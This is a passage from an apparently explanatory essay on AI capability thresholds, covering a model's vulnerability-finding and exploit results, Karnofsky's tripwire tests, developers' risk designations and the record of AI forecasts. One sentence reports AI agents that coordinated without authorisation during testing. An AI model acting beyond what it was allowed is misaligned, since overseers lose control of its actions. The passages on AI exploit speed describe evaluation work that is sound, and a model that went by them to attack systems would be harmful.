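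Critics also pointed to an experiment by the security company AISLE, where eight small, freely available models recognised a flaw that Anthropic had showcased. A reader of Newport's essay objected that AISLE had shown the models the faulty piece of code, often with hints. AISLE calls the results an upper bound on what such models would find alone. Recognising a flaw in one function is much easier than finding it in a whole program, so the experiment doesn't show that small models could have replaced Mythos Preview.

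Epoch AI thinks the model's main practical advantages in finding flaws are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. That could matter a good deal, because people have to check what an AI reports. If each report takes an hour to check, people spend ten hours per real flaw when one report in ten is correct, but only two hours when half are.

### What defenders and attackers did with it

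Defenders benefited first because Anthropic had chosen who could use the model. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that models like Mythos Preview did a year's worth of its security testing in under three weeks. Mozilla rated the model equal to elite human researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw.

By a rough count of Firefox's monthly security fixes, the model and the search tools each made a large difference. Wiblin's *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* gives about 25 fixes a month in 2025, 65 in February and March after Mozilla began using Opus 4.6 with an automated search system, and 423 in April. Mythos Preview and the search system accounted for most of the April total.

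Repairs then became the bottleneck. When Anthropic announced the model, developers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the possible flaws the model had found. Anthropic was paying outside experts to check reports before sending them on, to avoid overwhelming the volunteers who maintain much of this software.

A repair can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that much real-world harm comes from flaws that developers have fixed, on machines whose owners haven't installed the update. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the researchers found Mythos Preview could turn newly disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits in hours instead of weeks.

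This creates a threshold in the strict sense, between ability and power. A company that takes ten days to install updates is safe from an attacker who needs three weeks to exploit a disclosed flaw. It is exposed for one day to an attacker who needs nine days, and for almost all ten days to one who needs five hours. The danger begins when the attacker becomes faster than the company, and further speed adds little once the attacker needs only hours. The company can become safe again by updating sooner. Epoch AI expected that wide access to such models would force everyone to update sooner or suffer many more successful attacks.

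In the first months, there was little evidence that attackers had gained as much. GPT-5.5 was widely available and caused no obvious disaster. Wiblin suggests that safeguards may have worked, that criminals may have been slow to adopt the new tools, or that most break-ins were still undiscovered. He also withdrew a line from his April video about an AI that could break into "almost any computer on Earth", because Anthropic had not shown that Mythos Preview could get through every layer of a well-protected system. The AI agents that coordinated without authorisation in July were being tested, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what criminals were doing.

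### How much of the jump was a threshold?

The strongest evidence for a threshold comes from exploit development, where two models separated by about seven months of ordinary progress got very different results in the same set-up. The improvement looks more like a steep curve than a step. GPT-5.5 and the two versions of Mythos Preview fall at different points on that curve, and success on the 32-step attack went from none in ten attempts to three and then six.

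Anthropic reached the steep part of the curve when it did because it built a larger model. If it had kept improving at its old rate after Opus 4.6 in February, it would have had a model with the same general score by about mid-September. If the exploits depended on general ability, they would have come then, and defenders would have had five more months to prepare.

Spending could account for much of the rise in reported flaws, and the Firefox count looks dramatic partly because the model used the same two flaws repeatedly and the scoring was all-or-nothing. Whether the model's power rose as steeply as its exploit scores depends on how well it does against defenders who notice an intruder and respond. AISI was building simulations with active defenders to test this. Running Opus 4.6 through them on the same budget would show whether the gap between the two models remains when a mistake can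 end the attack.

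## How can a threshold be identified in advance, and why do forecasts miss it?

Fermi could predict which layer of his pile would start a chain reaction because he understood how uranium behaves. Nobody has a comparable theory of what makes an AI powerful. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares write that we don't know exactly what changed in our ancestors, and that if we did, we might know what to look for in AI. Researchers therefore start with a harm they want to prevent, work out which abilities someone would need to cause it, and design a test that would show whether a model has those abilities.

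### Working back from a harm

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls such an ability a tripwire. A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has the ability, and to delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready.

Karnofsky's main example is an attack with a chemical or biological weapon. Few people have the expertise to make one, and very few of them would want to. But an expert might be able to guide a beginner remotely by answering questions and looking at photographs. An AI that did this equally well would give everyone with access to it an expert adviser. The ability to test for is therefore giving good advice, rather than knowing biology, and the obvious way to test it is to see whether beginners succeed with the AI's help. Since nobody can run that test with a real weapon, he suggests using harmless laboratory tasks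 of similar difficulty and a control group without AI. According to an earlier paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the think tank that published his sketch, even the best models of the time probably fell short of this tripwire.

Karnofsky looked for threats with a substantial chance of causing over $10 billion in damage, or a smaller but real chance of causing over $100 billion. He also required that the ability behind each threat could be tested and might arrive fairly soon. He left out dangers that a developer could remove cheaply, because it makes more sense to deal with those immediately than to wait for a tripwire. The table lists five of his six tripwires, with the kind of test he proposes for each.

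| Ability | Test |
|---|---|
| Guiding a non-expert through making and releasing a catastrophic weapon | Beginners attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without the AI |
| Bringing a middling state weapons programme up to the level of the best experts of 2023 | People with some expertise attempt harmless versions of tasks that normally need top experts |
| Bringing a middling state's remote hacking up to the level of the best intelligence services | Hackers use the AI to attack organisations that have agreed to it |
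| Finding or exploiting valuable software flaws much faster | Security researchers use the AI and compare their rate of discovery with their usual one |
| Making professional persuasion much cheaper | Volunteers see either AI persuasion or traditional campaigning, and researchers compare the cost per changed mind |

The sixth is AI that can do all the work of a leading company's research teams at a similar cost, or that greatly speeds up AI progress compared with its 2022–2024 pace. Anthropic's version of this threshold is two years of progress in one year.

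The tests in the table are expensive, so developers mostly use easier ones, such as written questions about biology. Easy tests are informative only while most harmless models fail them. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, that 99% of dangerous models pass an easy test, and that 5% of harmless ones do too. A model that fails is almost certainly harmless, and one that passes has a 69% chance of being dangerous. If harmless models then improve until 90% of them pass, a model that passes has only an 11% chance of being dangerous, compared with 10% before the test.

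For this reason Karnofsky wants each tripwire to have a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within about a year. A model that passes might still be unable to cause harm outside the laboratory. But developers would have no practical way left to find out, so he thinks they should assume the model may well have the ability. The laboratory trial with beginners came close to a limit eval for the weapons tripwire, but companies had released much stronger models by the time the results came out.

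People can also disagree about what passing a test would mean. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (METR, 2025) reports median estimates of 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters if AI did better than human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. They would learn little from AI beating people at day-long research tasks, because many of them already expected that by 2027. The sample is small, but the typical participant would still think a threefold acceleration unlikely after AI had passed a very demanding test.

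### What "cannot rule out" means

In 2024 Karnofsky noted that the companies' definitions left a lot of room for interpretation. OpenAI, for example, referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" without saying how much help would count. It has since rewritten its framework around two levels. A model reaches High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open new ones. In hacking, Critical means roughly that a model can find and exploit serious flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

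In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in hacking for the first time, and described the decision as a precaution. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, was at Critical. On 1 September it placed Astra at that level, and two days later it began to release a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

A developer that can't rule out an ability has not shown that the model has it. Some of the doubt comes from the limited number of attempts. If a model fails a task in all of ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. To rule out a success rate above 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence, testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success. More attempts won't settle the matter if the task is unlike a real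 attack or if the testers don't know how to get the model to perform at its best.

A company's ability to rule out a capability therefore depends on its tests and on how much doubt it accepts, as well as on the model. Hacking ability may have risen from High to Critical in less than the seven months between OpenAI's two designations, because the company applied the High designation before it was sure that any model had reached that level.

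Anthropic's two levels for chemical and biological weapons resemble the first two rows of Karnofsky's table. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new ones that could do far more damage. In June 2026 the company reported that Claude Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not reached CB-2. The two findings are compatible, but an outsider can't tell from them how close the model was to CB-2.

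### Statistical warning signs

Some systems show warning signs before they change abruptly. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, by Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2009), describes such signs in ecosystems, the climate and financial markets. For example, a clear lake that receives more and more fertiliser can suddenly turn murky. As it nears that point, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances.

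Suppose that a share *a* of each disturbance remains after one step of time. If new disturbances keep arriving with a variance of σ², the lake's condition will fluctuate with a variance of

σ²/(1 − *a*²).

The variance is 1.3σ² when *a* is 0.5, 5.3σ² when it is 0.9 and 50σ² when it is 0.99. As *a* rises, someone who measures the lake regularly would see wider swings, and each measurement would be more like the one before. These signs can appear even if nobody knows where the tipping point is.

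The naming conventions that Centola's team studied should show this kind of warning. In the simple model of that experiment, one step is the time it takes for everyone's memory of past partners to turn over. When the committed minority is 20% of the group, about 29% of a small disturbance remains after each step. At 24%, just below the tipping point, about 83% remains. After five steps, the disturbance has practically vanished in the first group, but 39% of it remains in the second. A company running thousands of AI agents could check for this warning by occasionally disturbing them slightly and timing their recovery.

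The method works less well for the abilities of a single model. A finished model has no resting state to return to, and a company's successive models form a short, rising series. A model can start writing working exploits without anything slowing down first. AI that improves AI is a more promising case, because the follow-on effects of each gain last longer as the feedback gets stronger. But a company would have to separate those effects from the effects of new staff and new chips, with only a few models a year to study. Even in a lake, one large shock can cause the change without warning, and stormier weather can widen the swings when no change is coming.

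### An unknown set of abilities

Working back from a harm works only if the list of required abilities is right. Suppose an outcome takes five skills, and a model has a 90% chance of getting each of the first four right but only a 1% chance on the fifth. It succeeds 0.7% of the time. Improving the first four to 99% raises this only to 1%, while improving the fifth to 90% raises it to 59%. Testers who had overlooked the fifth skill would see their scores barely change as the model became dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares think a dozen different factors could be the missing piece in today's AI.

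Karnofsky avoids part of this problem by asking what risks would follow if an AI matched a certain kind of human expert and anyone could run copies of it. This way, he doesn't need to list the expert's skills. He also assumes that AI works like a remote employee, who can write code and talk to people but can't handle equipment or meet anyone in person. This approach would miss an AI that was dangerous without resembling any human expert. The tripwires for software flaws and persuasion partly cover that case, since they set a rate or a cost that no person could match.

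A human helper can also supply the missing skill, so testing the model alone can underestimate what the two could do together.

### Defences and better use

Karnofsky, like Sotala, thinks the danger depends on society's defences as well as on the AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 biology and biosecurity experts gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their models closed and resistant to misuse, and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers. By the experts' estimates, these measures would remove nearly nine-tenths of the extra risk without changing the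 AI's ability, so predicting when AI will become dangerous partly requires predicting what legislators will do.

A finished model can also cross a threshold through better elicitation, the effort to bring out its best performance. A developer may have a few weeks to test a model before release, whereas users have months to find better prompts, connect it to new tools or spend more on it. In AISI's simulated attack, for instance, a bigger budget would probably have helped Mythos Preview. Karnofsky argues that a test should show how close a model can come to the tripwire when used well, which requires skilled testers who make a serious effort.

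A model may therefore score poorly because testers failed to elicit its full ability. Even a perfect score gives only a lower limit on that ability, as METR and AISI found when their hardest tasks became too easy.

### Small errors, large misses

When success rises steeply with ability, a small error in forecasting a model's ability can make a forecast of what it can do useless. In the 2026 hacking results, a gain of 8.4 points on Epoch AI's scale (ECI) between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview multiplied the odds of success by 2.4 on CyberGym and by almost 400 on the Firefox test. Suppose someone had predicted that a future model would succeed 50% of the time on both tests. If the model turned out three points more able than expected, it would succeed 58% of the time on CyberGym and 89% on the Firefox test. If it turned out three points less able, it would succeed 42% of the time on CyberGym and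 11% on the Firefox test. Estimates of Mythos Preview's ECI score differed by two or three points even after the model existed.

Errors in the estimated rate of progress add up over time. Suppose that a dangerous attack requires a time horizon of 16 hours and the best model has reached two hours. Three more doublings would take 24 months at eight months each, but only 14 at 4.7 months each. AISI estimated both rates for hacking, within a few months of each other. A government planning in November 2025 with the slower rate would have expected the attack to become possible in November 2027. At the faster rate, it would be possible by January 2027. The government could easily be wrong about the required time horizon too. If eight hours were enough, the faster rate would leave about nine months to prepare instead of two years.

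Predicting results from smaller models can reduce some of these errors in forecasts of average scores on familiar tests, but it helps much less with forecasts of a single ability that no existing model has.

### Would weaker versions give a warning?

Christiano's view of gradual progress, however, suggests that before an AI can do something catastrophic, a weaker one will do a smaller version of it badly, and people will respond. Karnofsky left fraud off his list for this reason. If criminals began to use AI for fraud, early cases would lead banks to spend more on detection, perhaps using the same kind of AI, before the losses became enormous.

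Yudkowsky and Soares argue that by the time the signs are obvious, little time may remain. They compare someone who waits until AI is slightly better than humans at everything to a person who watches early humans make fire and asks to be woken when they are halfway to the Moon. Our ancestors took millions of years to get halfway and about two days to finish the trip. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe bacteria that double every hour in a dish. The colony takes a day or two to become visible and then covers the dish within hours. A dish that is 1% covered will be full in less than seven hours.

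A weaker version of a dangerous ability gives useful warning only if people recognise it and can respond faster than the danger grows. Banks can change their fraud checks in weeks, but a law on the sale of genetic material could take years. In hacking, Opus 4.6 had already produced two working exploits for Firefox, and Mythos Preview followed after two months. Nobody could have told from those two successes that the next model would usually succeed.

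Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superhuman AI would be fatal even without a fast takeoff. They say the possibility of one affects only how soon people must act. Karnofsky (2025) gives similar but milder advice in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, an article for policymakers. He argues that many risks haven't emerged yet but could do so quickly, because AI no longer has the stable and well-understood limitations it once had. If so, governments need to prepare some safeguards before weaker AI has caused any harm.

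### Sudden jumps in older technologies

In its search through the history of technology, AI Impacts (2019) measured each jump by calculating how many years the new progress would have taken at the average past rate, then subtracting the years that had actually passed. If a speed record had been rising by one mile per hour each year and then rose by 60 miles per hour after five years, the jump would be worth 55 years. A century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of progress would not count as a jump.

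AI Impacts prepared 21 case studies and examined 38 trends for jumps, measured by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had one of a hundred years or more. The trends contained 88 jumps in total, including 39 of at least a hundred years. Many of these are doubtful because the earlier data were sparse or noisy. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) therefore singled out the jumps that clearly broke with the past trend. Ten events caused such a jump of over a hundred years in at least one trend, and five more caused one of between ten and a hundred years.

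| Event | What jumped |
|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures |
| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | The same |
| Paris Gun, First World War | Altitude reached by a man-made object |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic |
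| George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction |

About a third of the trends (32%) had a clear jump of this size. The group chose many of its cases because someone thought they were abrupt, so this share is an upper limit for technology in general. In any one trend, clear jumps worth more than a century of progress happened about once in a thousand years.

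At least one capability threshold could have been foreseen. A ballistic missile has no engine power for most of its flight, so it can cross an ocean only if it is already moving extremely fast when its engines cut out. In the 1950s, rockets were improving more quickly than planes. Anyone who followed both trends could have worked out that weapon delivery times would fall sharply once rockets had enough range. When they did, the travel time from Moscow to New York fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

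Something similar had happened in 1919, when a plane broke the record for crossing the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 was about as fast as the fastest ocean liners of 1909, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Planes steadily gained speed and range, but this didn't affect the Atlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles. That plane was around four times as fast as the best liner. Atlantic crossing times would not have revealed that this jump was coming, but a forecaster could have seen it by tracking how far planes could fly. The equivalent for AI is to look for an ability that is improving quickly but isn't yet enough to complete any useful task by itself.

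A jump in a measurement isn't always a jump in power. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air when the previous record was about one mile, but the shells were small and the gun was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. Grace found more jumps in features such as size than in measures of overall performance. This gives some support to Christiano's claim that progress is smoother in whatever people are directly trying to improve.

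Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in pace. In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, someone who sees a jump should expect progress to stay faster than it was before.

Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, made a jump of ten years' progress, the group's cut-off. Each gained at most a few years' progress at once. Mythos Preview's lead of several months over the trend would have fallen far below the cut-off, so the study can't show whether jumps large enough to matter in AI are rare.

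### The record of AI forecasts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate and other topics. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the average probability each group gave to the AI progress that occurred.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
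|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated how fast progress would be. They weren't pessimistic about technology in general, since they greatly overestimated progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Neither group beat a simple formula that extended past trends. The institute explains that many questions concerned rare events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Such a formula does well until a trend breaks, so its success doesn't show that it could predict a threshold.

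The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel on AI. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the panel's median expert expected AI to score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. In October 2026 Todd, a member of the panel, compared several more of its forecasts with events. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and experts somewhat less. Only the heads of AI companies had generally been too optimistic. Developments they predicted within six months took between six and 18 months.

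Predictions of practical effects sometimes erred in the other direction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial with beginners. The virologists did worst, although they knew the most about the work. Their median forecast was that 40% of people with AI would complete the core tasks, compared with 16% for the superforecasters.

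| Question | Typical forecast | Outcome | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| When AI would match the best team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test | After 2030 | By April 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 | Todd |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |
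| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% | Todd |
| Share of beginners with AI who complete the core laboratory tasks | 27% | 5.2% | Parry and colleagues |

The two biology forecasts were wrong in opposite directions, although they concern almost the same danger. Experts thought the written test would remain out of reach for at least five years, but a model was about to pass it. Forecasters thought models of that generation would help beginners a great deal in the laboratory, but the models helped little. An expert who took the test result as a sign that the weapons threshold was near would have been misled. As Todd points out, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or the size of the economy. The pattern of underestimation is therefore clearest for test scores and revenue, and we can't assume it holds for power.

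Todd's own mistakes help explain the pattern. As a panellist, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. One reason he guessed too low was that he didn't know in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued. He had also thought of progress as adding percentage points, but a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large an advance as one from 10% to 20%. If the odds of success double at each step, a model that starts at 2% reaches about 4%, 8%, 14%, 25% and then 40%. Adding two points each time would give 12% after five steps.

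The largest miss was in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. An OpenAI model appears to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians haven't yet confirmed the proof. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that require new ideas. He was wrong about which ability was missing, and better extrapolation of test scores would not have corrected that mistake.

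Forecasters who follow AI closely have revised their estimates in both directions. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI would be able to take over all AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. In 2026, he moved his dates earlier after several models in a row did better than he expected, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo also moved a date earlier. He had expected AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than do without it by late 2029. Three months later he expected it by mid-2028, partly because of a new version of METR's measure and three newly tested models. If a few new data points can move a date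 by more than a year, the date is too uncertain to plan around.

Forecasters disagree far more about the longer term. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the spring of 2026, the median expert gave 2050 as the date when AI will outperform top professionals in almost all non-physical work, if that happens this century. Past accuracy is little help in settling such disagreements, because in the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks.
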